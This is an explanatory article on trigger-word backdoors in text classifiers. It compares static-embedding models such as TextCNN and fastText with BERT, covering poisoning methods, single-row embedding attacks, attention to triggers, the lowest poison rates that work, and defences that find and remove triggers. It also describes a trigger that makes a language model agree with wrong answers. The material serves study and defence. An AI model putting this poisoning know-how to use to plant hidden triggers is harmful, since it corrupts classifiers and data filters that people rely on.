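# Static and contextual embeddings in text classifiers: trigger-word backdoors and reliance on single words

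## Static and contextual word vectors, and the classifiers built on them

A text classifier labels a piece of writing, for example as spam or legitimate mail. Almost every modern classifier starts by turning each word into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers called the word's embedding. Some classifiers use static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. These include TextCNN, a small neural network from 2014, and most classifiers that use an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence one word at a time. Others use contextual embeddings, where the model computes each word's vector from the whole sentence. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its many successors work this way.

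Whether the choice between static and contextual vectors affects how well a classifier withstands attack is an open question. In *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) masked suspicious words to disable backdoors (behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger). This defence reduced TextCNN's accuracy on ordinary text far more than BERT's. In two sentences of an appendix, they suggested that static-embedding classifiers may be less robust because their predictions depend heavily on a single word. Fixed vectors may or may not cause that dependence. "Less robust" could mean easier to poison, harder to repair after poisoning, or likely to lose more accuracy when defended, and a model could be any one of these without the others.

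### Fixed vectors and computed vectors

A static embedding is a lookup table with one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. The classifier fetches the same row whenever the word appears, so "cold" gets the same numbers in "the soup arrived cold", where it describes temperature, and "she stayed home with a cold", where it means an illness.

The numbers in the table usually come from a separate round of training on unlabelled text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) presented two versions of the best-known method, word2vec. One is trained to predict a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors (four neighbours on each side worked best). The other, skip-gram, is trained to predict the words up to ten places away from a given word using that word's vector, with nearer neighbours sampled more often. In both versions,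 words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) supplied the other standard set of vectors, fitted to counts of how often words occur near each other across a whole corpus. A developer can instead fill the table with random numbers and let training on the classification task adjust them.

The contexts in which a word appears are a rough guide to its meaning. "Good" and "bad" occur in much the same phrases, and *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014), which introduced TextCNN, reported that the nearest neighbour of "bad" among the word2vec vectors was "good". After training on film reviews adjusted the vectors, the nearest neighbours of "bad" were "terrible", "horrible" and "lousy". Kim calls a table of word vectors "static" if training leaves it frozen and "non-static" if training adjusts it,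 and later work on TextCNN, such as *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), uses the same terms. Both variants are static embeddings in the sense that matters for the 2023 claim, because each table holds one vector per word, and that vector doesn't change from one sentence to the next.

A contextual embedding replaces the table with a function $f(s, i)$ that takes the whole sentence $s$ and a position $i$ in it. The two occurrences of "cold" now get different vectors. How different is something one can measure, and Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, did so for BERT and two other models of the time, ELMo and GPT-2. He collected the vectors that a model gave to one word in many sentences, stacked them into a matrix, and computed how much of their variance a single direction could account for:

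$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. This is an upper limit on how well one fixed vector could stand in for all the contextual ones. A value of 1 would mean that a static embedding loses nothing. Contextual vectors tend to crowd into a narrow cone, which makes any two of them look alike, so he subtracted the value he got for randomly chosen words. What remained was below 5% on average, in every layer of all three models.

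The words whose vectors varied most across contexts included "the", "of" and "to", which hardly have multiple senses. This does not fit well with the idea that a contextual model simply picks among a handful of senses for each word. The vectors still reflect the word's identity, however. Ethayarajh also found that two occurrences of the same word have more similar vectors than two different words, although less so in the upper layers.

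### TextCNN

TextCNN classifies a sentence in four steps. It first looks up a vector for each of the $n$ words, giving a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$. In Kim's version, each vector has 300 numbers.

The second step slides filters along the row. A filter is a set of learned weights $w$ that covers a window of $h$ neighbouring words. At each position the network multiplies the weights with the vectors in the window, adds a constant $b$ and passes the sum through a simple function $g$, which here turns negative values into zero:

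$$c_i = g(w \cdot x_{i:i+h-1} + b)$$

A filter $h$ words wide yields $n - h + 1$ responses on a sentence of $n$ words. In a worked example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the sentence has 11 words, so a filter two words wide gives ten responses and a filter four words wide gives eight.

In the third step the network keeps the highest response of each filter and throws the rest away:

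$$\hat{c} = \max(c_1, \dots, c_{n-h+1})$$

The last step, a linear layer, multiplies the surviving numbers by one set of weights per label, adds them up, and converts the totals into probabilities. Kim used 100 filters for each of three widths (three, four and five words), so a sentence of any length reaches the linear layer as 300 numbers. At every training step he set a random half of these to zero, a technique called dropout, which keeps the network from relying on any fixed combination of them.

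TextCNN keeps only the maximum score from each filter. This discards the position of the highest-scoring window, the number of other windows that scored nearly as high, and everything in those other windows. A word outside the highest-scoring window of every filter has no effect on the output. Context enters the calculation only through windows of at most five words, after the lookup has given each word its fixed vector.

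A stripped-down case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a TextCNN has windows of one word and just two filters, one that responds to favourable words and one that responds to unfavourable words. Its linear layer subtracts the second maximum from the first, and a result above zero means "positive". It reads the text "a moving film", with these responses:

| | a | moving | film | Maximum |
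|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive filter | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Negative filter | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The score is 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7, and the label is positive.

### LSTMs and averaged vectors

An LSTM (long short-term memory) network is a recurrent network that processes a sentence one word at a time. At each word, it updates a vector called the state, using the word's embedding and the previous state. Learned gates control how much of the old state to keep and how much to overwrite, which lets the network retain information from early in a sentence until the end. In the simplest classifiers, a linear layer then turns the final state into a label. Some versions also process the sentence from right to left.

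The line between static and contextual classifiers is less sharp than the names suggest, because an LSTM also uses context. After it processes "the soup arrived cold", its state depends on all four words. ELMo, one of the models in Ethayarajh's study, takes its contextual embeddings from the internal states of a two-layer LSTM trained to predict words in running text. An ordinary LSTM classifier counts as static because its inputs are rows from a fixed table and because the part that combines the words usually learns only from the labelled examples.

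The simplest of the static designs averages the word vectors and applies a linear layer to the average. The software library fastText made this approach popular. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), which introduced it, reported accuracy on par with the deep networks of the day on several tasks, at much higher speed. If $u_c$ stands for the weights of label $c$, the score of that label, leaving out any constant, is

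$$u_c \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_c \cdot x_i$$

On the right-hand side, each word has a fixed score for each label, and the text's score is the mean of its words' scores. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) concludes that one can replace any such classifier for $N$ labels with an equivalent one whose word vectors have only $N$ numbers. A plain two-label fastText model is, in effect, a dictionary with two scores for each word. Word order does not affect the score unless the developer adds pairs of adjacent words as separate entries, which is common. Because the model takes the mean rather than the maximum, every word contributes, with a weight of $1/n$.

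### BERT

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) builds on the transformer, a network design in which every position in a text can draw directly on every other. The model first cuts the text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, keeping common words whole and splitting rarer ones. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and "ing". The model also puts an artificial token, CLS (short for "classification"), in front of the text.

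Each piece then gets an input vector, which is the sum of three vectors: one for the piece itself, one for its position, and one that marks which text it belongs to in tasks that involve a pair. The vector for the piece comes from a lookup table, so BERT contains a static embedding. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two published versions, this table has 30,000 rows of 768 numbers, which make up about 23 million of the model's 110 million parameters. Ethayarajh treats the input layer as uncontextualised and uses it as the baseline for the layers above.

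Context enters through self-attention. In each layer, the model computes three new vectors from the vector at every position $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to mix the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad x_i' = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

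Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. If the query at "cold" matches the key at "soup", the new vector for "cold" includes a large share of the value vector at "soup". BERT-base does this twelve times in each of its twelve layers, with some further processing in between, and it uses words on both sides. The CLS position is updated in the same way, so its final vector draws on the whole text, and a linear layer computes the label from that vector alone.

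Most of the training happens before anyone chooses a classification task. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the word pieces in a text at random and trained the network to predict them from the surrounding text. They replaced 80% of the chosen pieces with a mask token and 10% with a random piece, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They did this because mask tokens do not occur in the later tasks, so a network that had to predict words only at masks would be poorly suited to ordinary sentences. At the same time, they trained the network to decide whether one passage really followed another in the source. The training text came to about 3.3 billion words, from books and the English Wikipedia.

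The developer then fine-tunes the model by adding the linear layer, which has only 1,536 new weights for two labels, and training the entire network, including the lookup table at the bottom, on labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues used three passes over the data for each task in the GLUE benchmark collection.

### Four datasets, and what else separates the models

Most of the experiments that bear on the 2023 claim use at least one of four public datasets. The figures below are from Li and colleagues, and the last column gives the accuracy of an unpoisoned BERT-base model.

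| Dataset | Texts and labels | Training texts | Average length (words) | BERT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 6,900 | 19.3 | 91.8 |
| OLID | Tweets, offensive or not | 11,900 | 23.9 | 81.8 |
| AG News | News items, four topics | 110,000 | 38.4 | 93.4 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 231.1 | 93.8 |

One word is about 5% of an average SST-2 sentence and less than half a percent of an average IMDB review. The same reliance on single words could therefore do a lot of damage on SST-2 and go almost unnoticed on IMDB.

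On SST-2, Kim's TextCNN variants with word2vec vectors scored between 86.8% and 88.1%, and the variant with randomly initialized vectors scored 82.7%. BERT-base scored 93.5% in Devlin and colleagues' tests, making roughly half as many errors as the best TextCNN. The lower figure of 91.8% in the table is probably due partly to training data, since Li and colleagues had 6,900 training examples for SST-2 and GLUE lists 67,000. Comparing TextCNN with BERT therefore also compares a weaker classifier with a stronger one.

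BERT-base is also about twenty times larger than Kim's model. For SST-2, with a vocabulary of about 16,000 words, Kim's table of word vectors holds about 4.9 million numbers and his filters hold another 360,000.

The word2vec vectors that Kim used were trained on 100 billion words of news, about thirty times as much text as BERT had, but only the vectors carry over to the new task. TextCNN's filters, which combine the words, start untrained and learn from a few thousand labelled sentences. BERT's twelve layers already learned to combine words during pretraining, very often from sentences with some words masked.

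None of this follows from the type of embedding itself. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023), a study of defences with mathematical guarantees, describes a text classifier as an embedding layer, such as GloVe or BERT, with a classification network on top, which can be recurrent, convolutional or a transformer. One could put TextCNN's filters over BERT's vectors, or a transformer over GloVe's. An experiment that kept the network the same and changed only the vectors would isolate the effect of the embedding. Comparing TextCNN with BERT does not, because they differ in network, pretraining, size and accuracy as well as vectors.

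### Where static classifiers are still in use

BERT-style models remain the usual choice for classification in general, according to Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), who trained a new one for Turkish in *MoganBert-TR*. Static embeddings are still used where the volume of text is enormous, especially for sorting web pages for the training data of large language models.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, describes one such pipeline. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. After some initial filtering, they used a fastText model to identify each page's language and kept the English pages. They then removed duplicates and applied two more fastText models to the remaining 9.7 billion documents, one to sort them into 24 topics and one to score their quality. They trained the topic model to imitate an existing transformer classifier,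 purely for speed.

In the Turkish project, Yılmaz and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model that judged the quality of web pages well but processed only 96.5 documents a second. They then trained a fastText model on about 480,000 of its keep-or-discard decisions. On new pages, fastText agreed with BERT 94.4% of the time and processed about 8,880 documents a second. An earlier fastText model, which learned directly from about 6,000 documents scored by a language model instead of from BERT's decisions, had stalled at around 54% accuracy, against 70.7% for BERT on the same labels.

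*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) lists public fastText classifiers from several data projects, including DCLM, GneissWeb and Nvidia's Nemotron, for quality and for subjects such as science and medicine. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested fastText among other classifiers for removing information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's training data. It needed orders of magnitude less compute than even a small language model, but they chose a small language model. Demand for quality filters may shrink, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large enough models trained for long enough do better on unfiltered data.

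The static classifier in all these cases is fastText, which averages its word vectors instead of taking a maximum as TextCNN does. These filters would therefore share a weakness that comes from using fixed vectors, but not one that comes from TextCNN's maximum.

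## How a trigger word takes control of a classifier

Anyone who can alter a few of a classifier's training texts can teach it a rule that its owner doesn't know about. For example, an attacker might target a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The attacker picks a string that almost never occurs in reviews, such as "cf", inserts it into a hundred positive reviews and changes their labels to negative. When the owner trains the classifier on the whole collection, it learns to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but also to associate "cf" with the negative label. It still labels ordinary reviews correctly, but when the attacker adds "cf" to a review, it labels that review negative, even if the review is full of praise.

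The planted behaviour is a backdoor, and "cf" is its trigger word. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, were concerned with backdoors that let spam past a filter or make hostile reviews count as favourable. They assume an attacker, such as an insider, who can alter part of the training data but does not control the training itself. Other attackers publish a trained model that contains a backdoor and wait for people to build on it.

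The same terms now also apply to models that write text. In the worked example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before a question makes a small language model agree with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested.

### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of texts from other classes that get the attacker's label once the trigger is in them. Write $t$ for the attacker's label, $w$ for the trigger, $x \oplus w$ for the text $x$ with the trigger inserted, and $f$ for the classifier. Over a set of test texts $x$ with correct labels $y$,

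$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) : y \neq t,\; f(x \oplus w) = t\}}{\#\{(x,y) : y \neq t\}}$$

The count leaves out texts that already belong to class $t$, because classifying them correctly would count as a successful attack. A classifier without a backdoor still scores above zero because it mislabels some texts as $t$. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a score of 9.0% for BERT without a backdoor on SST-2.

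Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on texts without a trigger. The attacker wants it to stay the same as it would have been without the attack, since a drop might make the owner suspicious.

The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, but the calculation varies between papers. Dai and Chen divide the altered texts by all training texts. Li and colleagues altered 15% of the texts in the class under attack, or about 7.5% of all training texts when two labels are equally common. Most experiments in *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2021) have a stated rate of 100%, meaning the final dataset includes a poisoned copy of every training text alongside the original, so half of it is poisoned.

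The attack with "cf" is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker changes the labels of the altered texts. Its weakness is that anyone who reads a glowing review marked "negative" can see that something is wrong (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023, *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*). In a clean-label attack, the attacker inserts the trigger only into texts that already have the desired label, so every label stays correct. This is harder to carry out because a review that already reads as negative contains plenty of other evidence for its label, which makes the classifier less likely to learn to rely on "cf".

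### Accidental clues, edited texts and shifted vectors

A classifier can also learn a misleading clue without any attacker. If most of the training reviews that mention a certain actor are negative, the classifier may treat his name as a negative word. Inside the model, this looks much like a backdoor. But an accidental clue is usually weaker, because the name also appears in positive reviews, and it causes mistakes on ordinary texts, which testing can reveal. An attacker can choose a word that ordinary texts do not contain, give every training example with that word the same label, and insert the word whenever they want the classifier to output that label.

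Dai and Chen also distinguish backdoors from evasion attacks, which don't alter the training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker searches for a small edit, perhaps a synonym or a misspelling, that changes the label a trained model gives a text. A backdoor attacker needs access to the data or the model beforehand, but knows in advance which word will work, and it works on nearly every text.

Static embeddings can also be poisoned without a trigger. *Humpty Dumpty* (2020) describes an attack on the text used to learn word vectors. The attacker changes which words occur near each other in that text, which moves the vector of a chosen word. Classifiers that use the vectors then make mistakes on unmodified texts. One attack can affect many classifiers because they may all use the same table of vectors.

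### Kinds of trigger

The simplest triggers are strings that hardly ever occur in normal writing. Yang and colleagues took theirs from "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", a list that many later papers also use. These strings work well but look odd to a reader, and defences such as ONION search for words that do not fit their surroundings.

In *BadNL*, Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of triggers: ordinary words, misspellings, invisible characters, fixed sentences, and a rare verb tense ("will have been losing"). Li and colleagues use the name "BadNL" only for the insertion of ordinary words, and distinguish low-, medium- and high-frequency versions by how often the trigger words occur in the training data. They inserted one trigger word into each SST-2 text, three into each OLID and AG News text, and five into each of the long IMDB reviews.

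Dai and Chen's InSent, the other standard attack, inserts a fixed sentence. Their triggers began with "I watched this 3D movie", which fits almost anywhere in a film review and expresses no opinion. They inserted the triggers at random positions, even mid-sentence, so that the classifier would respond to them anywhere in a review. They attacked an LSTM that used GloVe vectors and was trained on 10,000 IMDB reviews. With 100 poisoned reviews, the five-word sentence had an ASR of 82%, and a 15-word version had 95%. With 200, both exceeded 96%. Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's 84.5%.

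Li and colleagues ran all four attacks on BERT-base. Before any defence, the ASR (in per cent) was as follows:

| Trigger | SST-2 | OLID | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNL, low frequency | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BadNL, medium frequency | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BadNL, high frequency | 89.8 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| InSent | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than one point. The attack success rate (ASR) was below 97% only for common words on SST-2, where each text contained a single trigger.

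### Why a rare word is easy to tie to a label

Suppose the attacker inserts "cf" into 100 training texts and labels them all negative. If no other text contains "cf", every example of the word has the same label. Each training update on one of these texts therefore pushes the model's response to "cf" in the same direction.

Now suppose the attacker uses "film" instead, and "film" already occurs in 1,500 other texts, half of them negative. After the attack, 850 of the 1,600 texts with "film" are negative, or 53%. The word barely helps predict the label, so the pushes mostly cancel out. The classifier can still learn the attack if "film" appears in an unusual place or several times in a row, but that pattern is more complicated. Chen and colleagues note that common triggers also set off the backdoor by accident, because clean texts contain them.

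Word frequency had a small effect in their experiments. On SST-5, a version of the film-review data with five labels, they compared five hidden trigger words, from "film" (1,162 occurrences) to "colorful" (17), in an attack that blends the trigger's meaning with that of the word it replaces. When the trigger was at the beginning or end of a text, the attack success rate was above 95% for all five words and slightly higher for the rare ones.

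Simple counts reveal a strong link between a word and a label, even when all the labels are correct. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) examined a clean-label attack whose trigger was the ordinary word "seriously". On a statistic that compares how often each word occurs with one label and with the other, "seriously" scored 2.71 and the next highest word scored 2.34. From the counts alone, words that occur mostly with one label in real data look almost as suspicious as a planted word.

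Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, separated the effect of changing the label from the effect of repeating the trigger word. They inserted trigger words into 5% or 10% of the training texts, changed the labels in some runs but not others, and measured how far the words' vectors moved during training. The vectors moved much further when the labels had changed, while doubling the number of insertions made little difference.

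### The trigger in a TextCNN

The stripped-down TextCNN from the previous section gave "a moving film" a score of 1.7, which means "positive". Suppose that poisoned training has taught the negative filter to respond to "cf" with 5.0. The attacker adds the word to the end of the text:

| | a | moving | film | cf | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive filter | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Negative filter | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

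The score is now 2.0 − 5.0 = −3.0, so the label is negative, even though the score for "moving" hasn't changed. The attacker could have put "cf" at the front with the same result, because the maximum discards position. Adding another 200 words to the review, fifty of which scored 2.0 on the positive filter, would also leave the score at −3.0, because the maximum would still be 2.0. Only a single word that scored above 5.0 on that filter could make the label positive again.

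In a classifier that averages its word vectors, such as fastText, other words can outweigh the trigger. With the same numbers, each word contributes its positive response minus its negative one: 0 for "a", 2.0 for "moving", −0.3 for "film" and −5.0 for "cf". The average for "a moving film cf" is −3.3 / 4, or about −0.8, so the trigger still makes the label negative. But adding two more words like "moving" raises the sum to 0.7, and the label is positive again. To control the labels of long texts, an attacker has to train a stronger response to the trigger or insert it several times.

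Training can produce the response of 5.0 by changing the row for "cf" in the lookup table to match the negative filter, or by changing the filter to match the row. If the developer has frozen the table, only the filter can change. In a full-sized TextCNN, a trigger usually raises the responses of several of the 300 filters, and the neighbouring words in the window affect each response a little. A filter five words wide can cover all of "I watched this 3D movie".

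### A single poisoned row in BERT

Yang and colleagues showed that a trigger word can control a BERT classifier despite the other words in the sentence. They planted a backdoor by changing a single row of BERT's lookup table, which altered 768 of the model's roughly 110 million numbers and left the rest unchanged.

To find the new row, they inserted the trigger word into many sentences and ran them through a BERT model already trained to classify sentiment. They calculated which small change to the trigger's row would make the attacker's label more likely, applied it, and repeated. After every step they rescaled the row to its original length so that a check for unusually large vectors would not detect it.

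On SST-2, altering the trigger word's row gave an ASR of 100%, and clean accuracy stayed at the original model's 92.55% because the altered row isn't used when the trigger word is absent from the text. Poisoning the same data and retraining the whole model in the usual way also gave an ASR of 100%, but clean accuracy fell to 91.51%. On IMDB, the altered row gave an ASR of 99.2%, with clean accuracy 0.01 points lower. On SST-5, which has five labels, five rows were altered, one for each label, and each trigger produced its own label almost every time.

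The attack worked even without film reviews. The researchers inserted the trigger into general sentences from Wikipedia and fitted the trigger's embedding row to those. The attack success rate was 100% on SST-2 and 98.6% on IMDB. Retraining the whole model on the same sentences, instead of only that row, cut clean accuracy to 62% on SST-2 and 50% on IMDB, which is no better than guessing.

Embedding rows fitted to sentences of fewer than 50 words worked well on SST-2 but poorly on IMDB and long Amazon reviews. Rows fitted to sentences of more than 200 words achieved an ASR above 90% on both IMDB and the Amazon reviews. BERT's context therefore weakens a trigger somewhat, but an attacker can overcome this by fitting the row to long texts.

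The backdoor also survived further training. Yang and colleagues trained poisoned models for three more passes over clean data, as a user adapting a downloaded model would, and the ASR was still 100% on SST-2 and 98.8% on IMDB. *Fine-mixing* (2022), a paper on removing backdoors, suggests this happens because a small set of clean texts may contain only common words, so training on it hardly changes the embedding row of a rare trigger.

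The static embedding at the bottom of a contextual model can thus hold a complete backdoor on its own. The experiment assumes an attacker who can edit the model's weights and who calculates the best embedding row directly. It does not show where a backdoor is stored when an attacker only poisons the training data.

### Attention drawn to the trigger

One row can decide the label only if it influences the vector at the CLS position, which it does through self-attention. Each layer carries out self-attention in parallel units called attention heads. The attention weights come from an exponential function, so a word that matches much better than the others gets nearly all the weight.

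For "a moving film cf", suppose that in one head the query at CLS matches each of the three ordinary words with a strength of 1 and the trigger with a strength of 5. Leaving the artificial tokens aside, the weight on the trigger is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3e^1} \approx \frac{148.4}{148.4 + 8.2} \approx 0.95$$

In this head, the trigger makes up 95% of the new vector at CLS, so the head works almost like TextCNN's maximum. In a review of 231 ordinary words, the average length for IMDB, the same match gives the trigger a weight of only 0.19. This is consistent with the finding that short practice sentences were not enough for long reviews. Raising the match from 5 to 8 would bring the weight back above 0.8.

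Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in BERT models in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*. They trained many sentiment classifiers with and without backdoors, using neutral characters, words and phrases as triggers. They then looked for attention heads in which most positions attend mainly to the same token, and checked whether inserting the trigger drew that focus to it. In one example, the word "entirely" drew the focus away from "brilliant" and the label changed from positive to negative. On SST-2, 74% of the backdoored models had at least one head whose focus moved from a strongly positive or negative word to the trigger, compared with 16% of the clean models. For heads that had focused on punctuation or artificial tokens, the figures were 80% and 1%.

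Later measurements show a similar pattern in attention weights. Lyu and colleagues (2023) found that an average head in a model with a backdoor gave trigger words a weight of 0.125 and other words in the same texts 0.037. In the 1% of heads that concentrated most on the trigger, its weight was 0.89. Clean models showed almost no difference on average (0.042 and 0.040), although in their top 1% of heads the inserted word received 0.21 and the other words 0.077. Apparently an out-of-place word attracts some attention even when the model has not been trained to link it to a label. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) defined "trigger heads" as those in which most tokens attend mainly to the trigger, and found them in about 94% of 95 models with backdoors and in none of 94 clean ones.

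Lyu and colleagues tested whether the shift of attention to the trigger causes the wrong label by switching off all the heads whose focus had moved. Accuracy on texts with triggers rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Since the attacks had succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, roughly two thirds or more of these texts still got the wrong label. The experiment therefore supports only a partial causal role for the shift, although their paper presents it as the main cause of the backdoor and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats this claim.

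Work on larger models that generate text supports the same conclusion. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a trigger that makes a model switch languages, using a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. Features in the attention units detected the trigger very reliably, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Removing features from the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer adds its output to, could stop it.

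Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined three models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, in which three Latin words switch the output from English to French or German. The models detected the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers. Of the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger, three to six were also among the ten that normally determine the output language, so the backdoors largely reused existing parts of the models. If the same is true of BERT classifiers, a trigger such as "cf" would act through the parts that normally detect a bad review, but none of these studies tested that.

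### Traces in the embedding layer

Yang and colleagues put a backdoor into the embedding table on purpose. Ordinary data poisoning also leaves traces there, and two defences make use of them. *Fine-mixing* compares a suspect model with the original BERT from which its developer started. If the row of a word has moved by $\delta$ and the word occurs $f$ times in the data, the word's score is

$$\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\log \max(f, 20)}$$

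The embeddings of common words can change more because they are updated in more training steps, so the formula divides by a measure of frequency. The method resets the 200 rows with the highest scores to their original values and mixes the rest of the model with the original.

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* makes the traces clearer by limiting training to the embedding table. Jiang and colleagues poisoned 10% of SST-2 with a trigger word and trained BERT on it. The trigger's row in the table moved only about 0.01 further than other rows when they trained the whole model, but almost 0.1 further when they trained only the table. With the upper layers frozen, training can store the link between trigger and label only in the table.

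Their defence searches for triggers in three rounds. The first trains only the embedding table, with the rest of BERT frozen, and marks the rows that change most. The second removes BERT's twelve layers, connects the table directly to the final classification layer and trains the table again. The third deletes the words marked in the second round from the data and repeats the procedure to expose more complex triggers. The defence then overwrites the marked rows with the vector of the padding token, a meaningless filler, but only in the dimensions, out of 768, that changed more than average. Some further training on clean data repairs most of the damage.

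The second round amounts to a search with a static classifier, and it worked better against trigger words than the first round, which searches with the full model. On SST-2, the first round alone reduced the ASR of a word trigger from 100% to 17%, while the second alone reduced it to 8%. The first round worked better against triggers based on sentence structure, leaving an ASR of 30% compared with 37% for the second.

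With all three rounds, the ASR for trigger words fell from 100% to 6% on SST-2, 4% on OLID and 1% on AG News, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Results were about the same when the trigger was a fixed sentence. The ASR for sentence-structure triggers stayed higher, at 24% on SST-2 and 37% on AG News. The method also worked when the poison rate was only 0.7%, whereas most of the rival defences left the ASR near 90% or higher at that rate. These tests used only pretrained transformers, including the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, so they do not show how well the method would work on a TextCNN.

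In a side experiment, the researchers took the rows that the defence had marked for a trigger sentence and restored their values from before training, instead of overwriting them with padding. The ASR stayed at 99.9%, whereas padding reduced it to 5.5%. The backdoor was therefore stored in BERT's upper layers, which had learned to respond to the ordinary vectors of words such as "watched" and "movie", rather than in the changes to the table. Padding worked because it kept those vectors from reaching the upper layers. The comparison covered only a trigger sentence and a sentence-structure trigger, so a rare word like "cf" might leave more of the backdoor in its own row.

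The trigger enters BERT through an embedding table, as it does in a TextCNN. Replacing static embeddings with contextual ones therefore does not keep the trigger out, and any difference in robustness between the two kinds of model must come from how they process the trigger's vector after the lookup.

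## Which kind of model is easier to poison

Most published trigger-word attacks succeed almost every time on any classifier, so they are of little use for comparing models. Differences appear only when the attack is harder, for example when few training texts contain the trigger or when those texts keep their correct labels. A handful of studies trained static and contextual classifiers on the same poisoned data with no defence in place. In most of them, the contextual models needed less poisoned data, contrary to what one would expect if static classifiers were easier to poison. One result points clearly the other way, and nearly all the comparisons have flaws.

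### The lowest poison rate that works

In *BFClass*, Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers with more parameters needed less poison to reach an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. They tested a CNN of Kim's design, BERT, and XLNet, a pretrained transformer from 2019. For each model, they inserted a word at random positions in IMDB reviews, changed the labels to "positive", and looked for the lowest poison rate that gave an ASR above 90%, repeating this with words of very different frequencies. The paper is mainly about a defence, which uses this rate to decide whether a suspicious word is common enough in the data to be a trigger.

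For BERT, they summarised the results as a lower limit that rises in a straight line with the frequency of the trigger word:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\min}(w) \ge 0.092\,\rho(w) + 0.15$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is the percentage of training texts that contain the word $w$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}(w)$ is the lowest successful poison rate, also in per cent. The researchers drew the line underneath their measurements, so it describes BERT on one dataset and is not a general law. For their 42,500 training reviews, it gives these values:

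| Trigger word | Texts that contain it | Lowest poison rate | Poisoned texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very rare word | about 0% | 0.15% | 65 |
| A word of medium frequency | 5% | 0.61% | 260 |
| "the" | 92% | 8.7% | 3,680 |

The intercept of 0.15 is the limit for a word that clean texts hardly ever contain. The slope means that for every 100 clean texts containing the word, the attacker needs about nine more poisoned ones. The limit applies only when the trigger is placed at random positions. With "director" as the trigger and a poison rate of 0.5%, below that word's limit of 0.66%, the ASR was 22.9% at random positions and 99.6% when the word always went in the same place.

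A slope of 0.092 is surprisingly low. For example, a word might occur in 5% of the reviews, or 2,125 of them, half of which are negative. In their main experiments, Li, Mekala and colleagues used a poison rate of 1% for each such word. If the attacker adds the word to 425 negative reviews and labels them positive, about 1,490 reviews that read as negative now contain the word, and only 29% of these are labelled positive. A classifier that detected only whether the word was present would do best to ignore it. Yet BERT learned the backdoor, with an ASR of 94.9%, and lost only 0.3 points of clean accuracy. It most likely detected signs that someone had inserted the word, such as a poor fit with the words around it.

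BERT can use the whole sentence to detect that a trigger word fits poorly, while a TextCNN can use only windows of a few words. This may be why the TextCNN needed more poisoned data. If so, the gap between the two models should shrink when the trigger is a string like "cf", which clean texts do not contain.

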